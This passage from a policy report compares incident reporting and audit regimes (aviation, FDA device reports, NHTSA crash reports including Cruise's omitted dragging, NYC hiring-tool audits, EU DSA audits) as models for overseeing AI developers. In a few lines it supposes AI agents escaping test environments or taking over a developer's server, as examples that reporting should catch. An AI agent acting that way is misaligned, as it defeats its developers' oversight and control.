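| Recorders survive the crash, and the law protects them | The developer holds the logs and may delete them | The law would have to require preservation |
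| Authorities count flights | Only the developer knows how often people use its model | Outsiders cannot calculate a rate of failure |

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, doubts that methods from older industries can be applied to AI unchanged. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argued that these methods depend on defining the conditions in which a system will operate, and that developers of general-purpose models have not done this. An airliner carries people between airports, while one language model may both write software and advise patients. This is a strong objection to certifying a general model as an aircraft is certified, but a weaker one to investigating failures, because an investigator only has to explain what one system did on one occasion.

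Software that changes weekly can still be investigated, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, its instructions and its tools, and run them again, which nobody can do with a wrecked aeroplane. But the developer has to save all of these before repairing anything, and an investigator has to be able to use them.

Confidential reporting would need more redesign. ASRS receives more than 100,000 reports a year, so it can easily hide one pilot's identity, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a report could identify both the company and the engineer who filed it. That engineer would also probably be most afraid of being fired or sued, not of losing a licence. An AI version of ASRS would therefore have to protect people who report from their employers, which the FAA's waiver does not do, and keep some reports from the public.

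Other fields that copy aviation's reporting systems may also neglect the work that should follow a report. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals had borrowed aviation's practice of collecting reports but did too little to investigate them and act on the results. They collected huge numbers of reports but learned less than they had hoped.

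In 2022 the United States government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, to examine major cyberattacks. The board had no subpoena power, and several of its members worked for technology companies. In 2024 it still produced a severe report on Microsoft's security failures. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI board would need its own statute, full-time staff and a legal right to evidence to reduce the risk of the same problems.

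## Medical devices and automated cars: what mandatory incident databases catch and miss

People in aviation learn a lot from mistakes that others report voluntarily and in confidence. For medical devices and automated cars, the United States relies more on compulsory reports from companies, which federal agencies publish in databases that anyone can search. The device and car reporting systems already cover some AI, so they show how well compulsory, public reporting works for software that can give wrong results while running normally.

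### Who must report a faulty medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports from manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", which include hospitals and nursing homes but not doctors' offices. Individual doctors and patients may report a problem but don't have to.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
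| Manufacturer | Events that require action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has asked for in writing | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Certain malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
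| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Medical device manufacturers must report a malfunction if a repeat would probably kill or seriously injure someone (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). The rule therefore covers some near misses, unlike the state AI laws. But hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the manufacturer may never hear of them.

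The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database after removing patients' identities and trade secrets. Each entry has coded fields and a written account of the event. Under the FDA's rules, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, which makes reporting a little less risky for the company.

These duties cover only software that counts as a medical device. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), that means AI intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling. If a hospital's scheduling software kept moving urgent patients to the back of the queue, nobody would normally have to file a device report.

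### Why MAUDE cannot give failure rates

To calculate how often a device fails, you need to know how many times it failed and how many times people used it. MAUDE does not record use, and its count of failures has gaps and duplicates, as NASA's aviation reports do. The person reporting may also be wrong about the cause of a failure.

Two products in the study by Babic and colleagues show that report counts can be misleading. A blood glucose monitor sold directly to patients had 275 reports, but many described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. The glucose monitor's maker may also have been more diligent about reporting.

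Many manufacturer reports of medical device adverse events arrive late. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) studied reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA from September 2019 to December 2022. Of more than 4.4 million reports, 13.6% missed the 30-day deadline (Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*), and 9.1% arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event (HealthDay, *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, 2025). Late reports and those with missing or invalid dates together made up nearly 30% of the total (Schneider, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, 2025).

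Three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025), so the FDA could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. But the study had to rely on each manufacturer's own account of when it learned of an event, so it could not detect a company that gave a falsely late date.

For about two decades, the FDA also let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems to a separate database that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News revealed the scale of this reporting in 2019. In 2016, for example, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 of malfunctions alone. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released records of about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999.

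A newer programme lets manufacturers group similar malfunctions into one summary, which the FDA publishes in MAUDE. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for the programme. One entry can represent many malfunctions, so counting entries will underestimate the number of malfunctions.

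### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. The glucose monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 63% of these reports. Babic and colleagues also attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but their table doesn't support that figure, since the four largest product categories in it together account for 82%.

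About 91% of the reports concerned malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Only two concerned deaths, and the family members who reported them did not blame the devices. In another case, software that analyses blood flow to the heart appeared to have missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake.

Many reports lacked basic information, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

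| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% (65% by the paper's own counts) | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Where a device is used matters more for AI than for most hardware. A hip implant should work equally well in any hospital, but a model trained on one hospital's patients may perform worse on another's.

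The study by Ren and colleagues can be used to test whether MAUDE gives warning of serious problems. By the end of August 2024, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. Only 14 of those 43 had MAUDE reports. European safety notices covered another seven, and the remaining 22 appeared in neither source. An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern, in which 5.8% of devices had been recalled but only 5.2% had reported adverse events.

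This means that a buyer should not treat an empty MAUDE search as evidence that an AI device is safe. It doesn't prove that hospitals or manufacturers failed to report anything, because a manufacturer can find a fault and recall its product before anyone is hurt, and the researchers matched records by product and company names, which can miss some records.

### Errors that no single case reveals

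The FDA designed its reporting form for events such as a pump stopping or a wire snapping, where somebody can usually identify when the device failed. An AI model can perform poorly for years without any identifiable moment of failure.

Suppose a hospital uses software that the manufacturer says will find 90% of cancers on a scan. Over a year, 1,000 of the hospital's patients have cancer.

| Patients | With cancer | Found | Missed | Share missed |
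|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 800 | 740 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Smaller group | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

The software performs exactly as promised overall, but it is almost three times as likely to miss cancer in the smaller group. Each missed cancer looks like one of the expected errors. Even if the hospital reported all 100, most would come from the larger group, and the reports would not include the cancers the software found. Someone has to compare results across all patients to see the problem.

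Babic and colleagues make the same point about predictions. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the model may still be right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, something is wrong.

A model can also get worse after release, which specialists call drift. A hospital may start treating older patients, or the link between a symptom and a disease may change. Performance then falls gradually, so there is no single event to report. Doctors who notice that the software has become unhelpful may ignore its output, and nobody has to report that either.

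Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months whether they have significantly changed the training data and whether the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. An alternative is a label, like those on food, that describes the patients on whom the manufacturer tested the model. A hospital could learn from the label that its own patients are different, but not that the model's performance had fallen since testing.

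Both ideas depend on information that the manufacturer may not have. It knows what its model predicted, but may have to learn from the hospital which patients turned out to be ill. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), the editorial published with the study of late reports therefore called for active surveillance, which means looking for problems in routine care data instead of waiting for someone to report them. This would suit AI well, because routine records could show both the prediction and the outcome.

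The FDA has taken only small steps in this direction. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift, but this created no new duty. In January 2026 it relaxed its approach to some software that gives doctors recommendations. That April, IMDRF, an international group of regulators that includes the FDA, published a draft on managing AI devices from design onwards, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The draft advises manufacturers but does not set what they must submit in any country. None of these steps changed the three main types of event on the FDA's form: death, injury and malfunction.

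### Crash reports for automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of certain crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order applies to companies the agency has named, which numbered 106 in May 2026.

The order covers two types of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. A crash counts if the system was in use between 30 seconds before the crash began and the crash's end, so handing control back to the driver just before impact doesn't exempt the company from reporting.

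The table shows the current deadlines under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | 5 days | No report |
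| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of the crash. A news article or a customer's complaint counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. This is clearer than California's AI law, under which a developer could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating.

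Until the order took its present form in June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The agency also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away, and raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in crashes of automated vehicles.

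Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to disclose, a less obvious change that may matter more for AI. Without those reports, outsiders can't easily tell a company with no crashes from one that has stopped reporting. California's AI law has the same weakness. Confirming every three months that it knew of no reportable incident would take a frontier developer very little effort.

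The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect this kind of information, and the last approval, granted in March 2023, was for three years. NHTSA asked the office to reinstate it in a notice published in May, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Companies do not have to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval, so a company that missed a report during a gap in approval might use this as a defence.

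Anyone can download the reports, which the agency updates monthly. Companies can request confidentiality for only three items: the system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, argues that companies should rarely be able to withhold that account, since the crash happened on a public road. Even so, the public gets far more information than under the state AI laws, which keep every individual report confidential.

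These reports can reveal a pattern in crashes that would attract little attention individually. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating the self-driving company Avride after 16 reported crashes in Texas, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to stop for obstacles. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to correct the software. Only one of the crashes caused an injury, and it was minor, so a law that required reports only after deaths or serious injuries would not have covered any of them.

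### Why crash counts mislead

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA publishes the crash data on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, where it warns that a company may report more crashes simply because its vehicles drive more.

Crash counts can be misleading without mileage. Suppose one robotaxi company reports 100 crashes in a year over 50 million miles, and another reports 20 crashes over 2 million miles. The second company reports fewer crashes, but its crash rate is five times as high, at 10 per million miles compared with 2.

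Adjusting for miles driven is not enough to make a comparison fair. A car on an empty motorway faces fewer hazards per mile than one in a city centre, and a company may not know about all its crashes. If the second company in the example learned of only half of its crashes, its true rate would be 20 crashes per million miles.

In 2026, several organisations asked NHTSA to change the order, and the agency declined to add mileage to the required reports. It called the order an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and said it could request mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, because 16 similar crashes are worth investigating however far the cars have driven. But without mileage, the reports are less useful to a city deciding which robotaxi company to allow on its streets.

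AI developers could provide a similar measure of use. A report that agents left their test environment 80 times would suggest a far more frequent problem if the company had run 1,000 tests than if it had run 10 million. The number of tests, or the hours that agents spent working, would let officials see whether the problem was getting worse. Reporting these figures would also keep developers that test more, and therefore find more failures, from looking careless.

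### Crashes that the manufacturer never hears about

A reporting duty that begins when a company receives notice of an incident works poorly if the company has no reliable way to receive that notice. Robotaxi companies closely monitor their own fleets, but private owners drive most cars with Level 2 systems, and the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner calls.

In early 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when federal investigators contacted the company.

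Ford was already collecting data from its cars through two programmes, but the NTSB found that one recorded nothing from the Philadelphia car's final trip and the other stopped recording 23 seconds before the crash. Ford had designed both to evaluate how its systems performed, and neither sent basic crash information, such as whether an airbag had opened.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that the federal database probably omits some Level 2 crashes. It recommends that new cars with these systems automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash that meets the reporting criteria. Consumer Reports would go further and require companies that can receive data from their cars to use it to find reportable crashes.

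The gap also distorts comparisons between manufacturers. A company whose cars send it detailed data will report more crashes than one that waits for complaints, even if the two companies' cars are equally safe.

NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses, citing the extra work for companies. It estimates that a crash report takes about two hours to prepare, and it expects about 3,700 reports a year on Level 2 crashes and 5,400 on crashes involving automated driving systems. Cars may brake sharply to avoid a collision so often that reports of every near miss would overwhelm the agency. Serious near misses in AI, such as an agent taking over its developer's server, should be rarer, so the objection is weaker there.

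### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The Cruise car hit the woman and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise filed the one-day report that NHTSA's order then required. The report described the collision but did not mention the dragging, and neither did the company's ten-day update. The omission made the crash look mainly like the fault of the driver who had fled, and it hid a defect in Cruise's software, which did not recognise that a person was under the car.

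The dragging became known because the car had recorded it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that connection problems had interfered. It also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

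The law firm did not find that Cruise intended to deceive regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
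| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, with closer supervision for at least two years |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

Losing its permits damaged Cruise much more than the fines, which were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions of dollars. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. AI models don't need a permit in California, so the state's officials have no comparable power over them.

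Some organisations asked NHTSA in 2026 to require independent checks of companies' reports. The agency refused, arguing that checks would delay the reports and that it already compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumers' complaints. Such comparisons work fairly well for crashes on public streets, which usually leave witnesses and damaged vehicles. An AI agent's escape from a private test may leave no such traces, so an official who receives a short report about it would need the power to demand the developer's logs.

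## Audits of hiring tools and online platforms: what legal mandates have produced

Reports of device faults and car crashes start with a case somebody noticed, whereas an audit can compare a system's results across everyone it was used to assess. Two laws have required audits for long enough to show what they produce: New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers the largest online platforms and search engines. These platforms and search engines use AI to recommend, rank and remove content.

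### What the bias audit measures

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An independent auditor calculates the share of applicants within each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two that the tool selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio, which is the audit's main result.

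If 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the tool selects 30 from A and 20 from B, the impact ratio for B is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

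The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. The audit also doesn't cover disability, age or pregnancy, and it can miss bias against a group within one of its categories. Suppose the supermarket's software from the earlier example screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, including 100 mothers returning to work. It selects 30% of the men and 30% of the other women, but none of the returning mothers. In total it selects 270 women, or 27%, so its impact ratio is 0.9 and it easily passes the four-fifths rule.

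The audit also doesn't show how an employer uses the scores. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer with 500 applicants for one job might interview only the top ten. Two groups can have similar shares above the median but very different shares in the top ten.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. They found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. They also found problems with the data:

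- Auditors may combine results from several employers, so an audit on one employer's website may contain little or none of that employer's own data.
- About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of real applicants, and some of this consisted of randomly generated scores.
- Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.
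- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown.

The last problem can greatly change the result. Suppose 50 more people applied in the example above, and the employer does not know which group they belong to. If all 50 were from group B and the tool rejected them, B's selection rate would be 20 out of 150, and its impact ratio would fall to 0.44. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.56. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme, but when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was still 28%, which is enough reason to be cautious about a passing score.

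### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job applicant would, each spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports for 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the hiring software for 13, with only 11 employers having both.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself which case it is in. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have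 an audit that it prefers to hide. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a much more expensive case. Auditors in a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why.

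Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The less favorable figure from Gerchick and colleagues, 53%, is compatible with this because it counts every audit with at least one low ratio, and each audit contains many ratios. But if employers tend to withhold bad audits, neither study can show how fair hiring software in New York is.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed.

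Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Unsurprisingly, the department received very few complaints.

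The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies published the results. One company could have had several potential violations, and none was confirmed, so 17 of the 32 companies did not necessarily break the law. The companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the exercise could not find employers that should have published one and did not.

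Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller found that the department could do so but rarely did. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. These included better handling of complaints and closer checks of the audits. It declined to look into why so few people complained, to search for violations beyond complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

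WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner, and that the mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical capacity. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects closer attention to decisions made by algorithms and advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. None of this changes who decides whether an employer needs an audit, so the department will still have to investigate employers that publish nothing.

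### Colorado and the move away from audits

Other states have considered bias audits and mostly chosen lighter requirements. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to assess the effects of their own high-risk systems. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops those impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, and to make certain disclosures after a bad outcome, such as a refusal or a worse price.

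Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Connecticut based part of its law on New York's, but replaced the audit with written notices that employers must give applicants and employees from October 2027. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, point out that Connecticut courts may still consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. This gives employers some reason to test, but does not require them to publish the results. Notices are inexpensive and easy to get right, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from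 one whether the software treats people like her worse than others.

### How audits work under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform or search engine hires the independent auditor and pays for the yearly audit. The auditor checks whether the service has met its duties under the Act, such as handling complaints properly, explaining its recommendation systems, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to children. The service must answer the auditor's questions and give the auditor access to its data and premises.

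The rules on independence are stricter than New York's. An auditing firm:

- must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to in the following 12;
- may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row;
- may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion on some point may say so if it explains why. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend improvements and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and say what it will do instead. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) is one such report.

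### What the platform audits found

Nineteen services published the first DSA audits in late 2024. The audits covered 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that auditors gave adverse or qualified opinions on 18 of the 19 services. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform could do well on most of its obligations and still receive a negative opinion. The results at least show that auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them.

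The standard the auditors applied is a weaker point. The DSA often uses general terms, such as "reasonable" or "effective", that somebody has to define before an auditor can check them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the reports disclosed benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. If a platform defines a "timely" answer to a complaint as one within 30 days, the auditor may check only whether the platform met that deadline. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined how auditors dealt with recommendation systems, the profiling of children and targeted advertising, wrote that little was known about how well the audits verify compliance.

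Some auditors in the first round also declined to conclude on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. They understandably did not want to contradict a regulator in the middle of a case, but this left readers without an independent opinion on the most disputed questions. FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, did criticise the company on points under investigation. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (DSA Observatory, 2025) reports that X then hired a different auditor, BDO, and interprets the change as a substitute for acting on FTI's recommendations. A company can have other reasons to change auditors, but other firms competing for this work will have noticed that X replaced an auditor that had criticised it.

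The second round covered 23 services. Content moderation drew more negative opinions than any other subject, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). By the beginning of December 2026, platforms had published only part of the third round. The clearest disagreement between a platform and its auditor in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) involves Pornhub, which again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger their privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting children, as it had the year before, but FTI has no power to make Pornhub check ages.

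Only the Commission can fine a very large platform for that sort of failure. Its fines under the DSA have reached €870 million, 86% of it from the online marketplaces AliExpress and Temu, according to Scott (2026) in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. The other €120 million was imposed on X.

| Platform | When the Commission opened its case | When the platform's first audit appeared | Fine |
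|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | Late 2024 | €120 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Late 2024 | €550 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | 2025 | €200 million |

In all three cases the Commission acted before it could have read a published audit. The audits may have helped it later, and the order of events partly reflects how new the system was. But there is little public evidence so far that an audit has alerted the Commission to a problem it did not already know about. The Commission also continues to open and pursue cases against platforms that have been audited several times. In November 2026, for example, the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act.

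DSA audits will soon cover a general-purpose AI service. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A service has four months before most of the duties apply and about a year after that to complete its first audit, so OpenAI should publish ChatGPT's first audit around the beginning of 2028. It will examine how OpenAI runs the service under the DSA, not how the company trains or tests its models.

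### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA provides a second check, by researchers whom the platform neither chooses nor pays. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and how many people viewed them. Since October 2025, they have also been able to request internal data, which requires approval from a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator.

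For the second route, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to object that it does not have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

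Research using platform data can answer questions that an audit leaves open. An auditor might confirm that a platform has a procedure for removing posts that promote self-harm, and that staff follow it. A researcher with the right data could measure how often the platform still recommends such posts to 14-year-olds. Researchers can also choose to study questions that the platform would prefer to avoid.

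The platforms still control the data, and some have resisted sharing it. X's fine was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and in October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok for making access too burdensome. KPMG also names Article 40 as an emerging point of pressure in the audits. Researchers work slowly and study what interests them, so they cannot replace a yearly check of every obligation. Research and audits work best together, with researchers testing whether the procedures that auditors approve have any effect.

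ChatGPT's designation also brings it under Article 40, so researchers will have a legal way to get some of the data about how Europeans use it. No American state law on frontier models gives them one.

### Lessons from both laws

The two laws differ most in who decides whether the audit duty applies. In New York, employers decide for themselves, and Wright and colleagues found audits from 18 of 391 employers. In the EU, the Commission designates platforms, largely by their user numbers, and all 19 in the first round published an audit. This comparison somewhat overstates the EU's advantage, because two dozen famous companies are much easier to monitor than thousands of employers. New York could still narrow the gap by covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result, which is roughly what Wright and colleagues recommend.

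Both laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. An experiment on pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence that this matters. For some factories, a central fund paid the auditors, officials assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Since the experiment changed several things together, it doesn't show how much was due to the payment alone. But it suggests that banning fees that depend on the result, as both the DSA and the Illinois law on frontier developers do, leaves much of the problem in place, because an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

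Both laws' audit standards fall short. New York gives auditors an exact formula but no pass mark, so a company can report a poor result and keep using the tool. The EU imposes a duty on platforms but lets them help define what counts as meeting it, so a platform can get a good result by aiming low. It would help if a public body set both the measurement and the level that counts as failure, although nobody has yet done this well for something as broad as "systemic risk".

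Published audits can also be hard to find or read. New York has no central collection, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a public archive with a standard format. DSA reports are easier to find but long and legalistic, and Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication, built an AI tool in 2026 to search them. Regulators in both New York and the EU had the power to act on a bad audit but, for different reasons, seldom appear to have begun enforcement because of one.

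Defenders of these laws argue that the capacity the first audits build matters more than their findings. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but think it may do some good by making employers measure their tools, discuss how they use them and ask whether they need them. There is some evidence for this. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others doing the same even though nobody was enforcing the law. This helps applicants only if the human recruiters who replace the software are fairer, which no audit measures.

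The law also created work for at least 11 auditing firms, and the published audits, though many were poor, let researchers work out what a better law would require. Those results were reasonable for a first year, but they become a weaker excuse with each round of audits. Regular auditing does not seem to be firmly established in New York, where Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023.

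## Audits of the largest AI developers: scope, independence and standards

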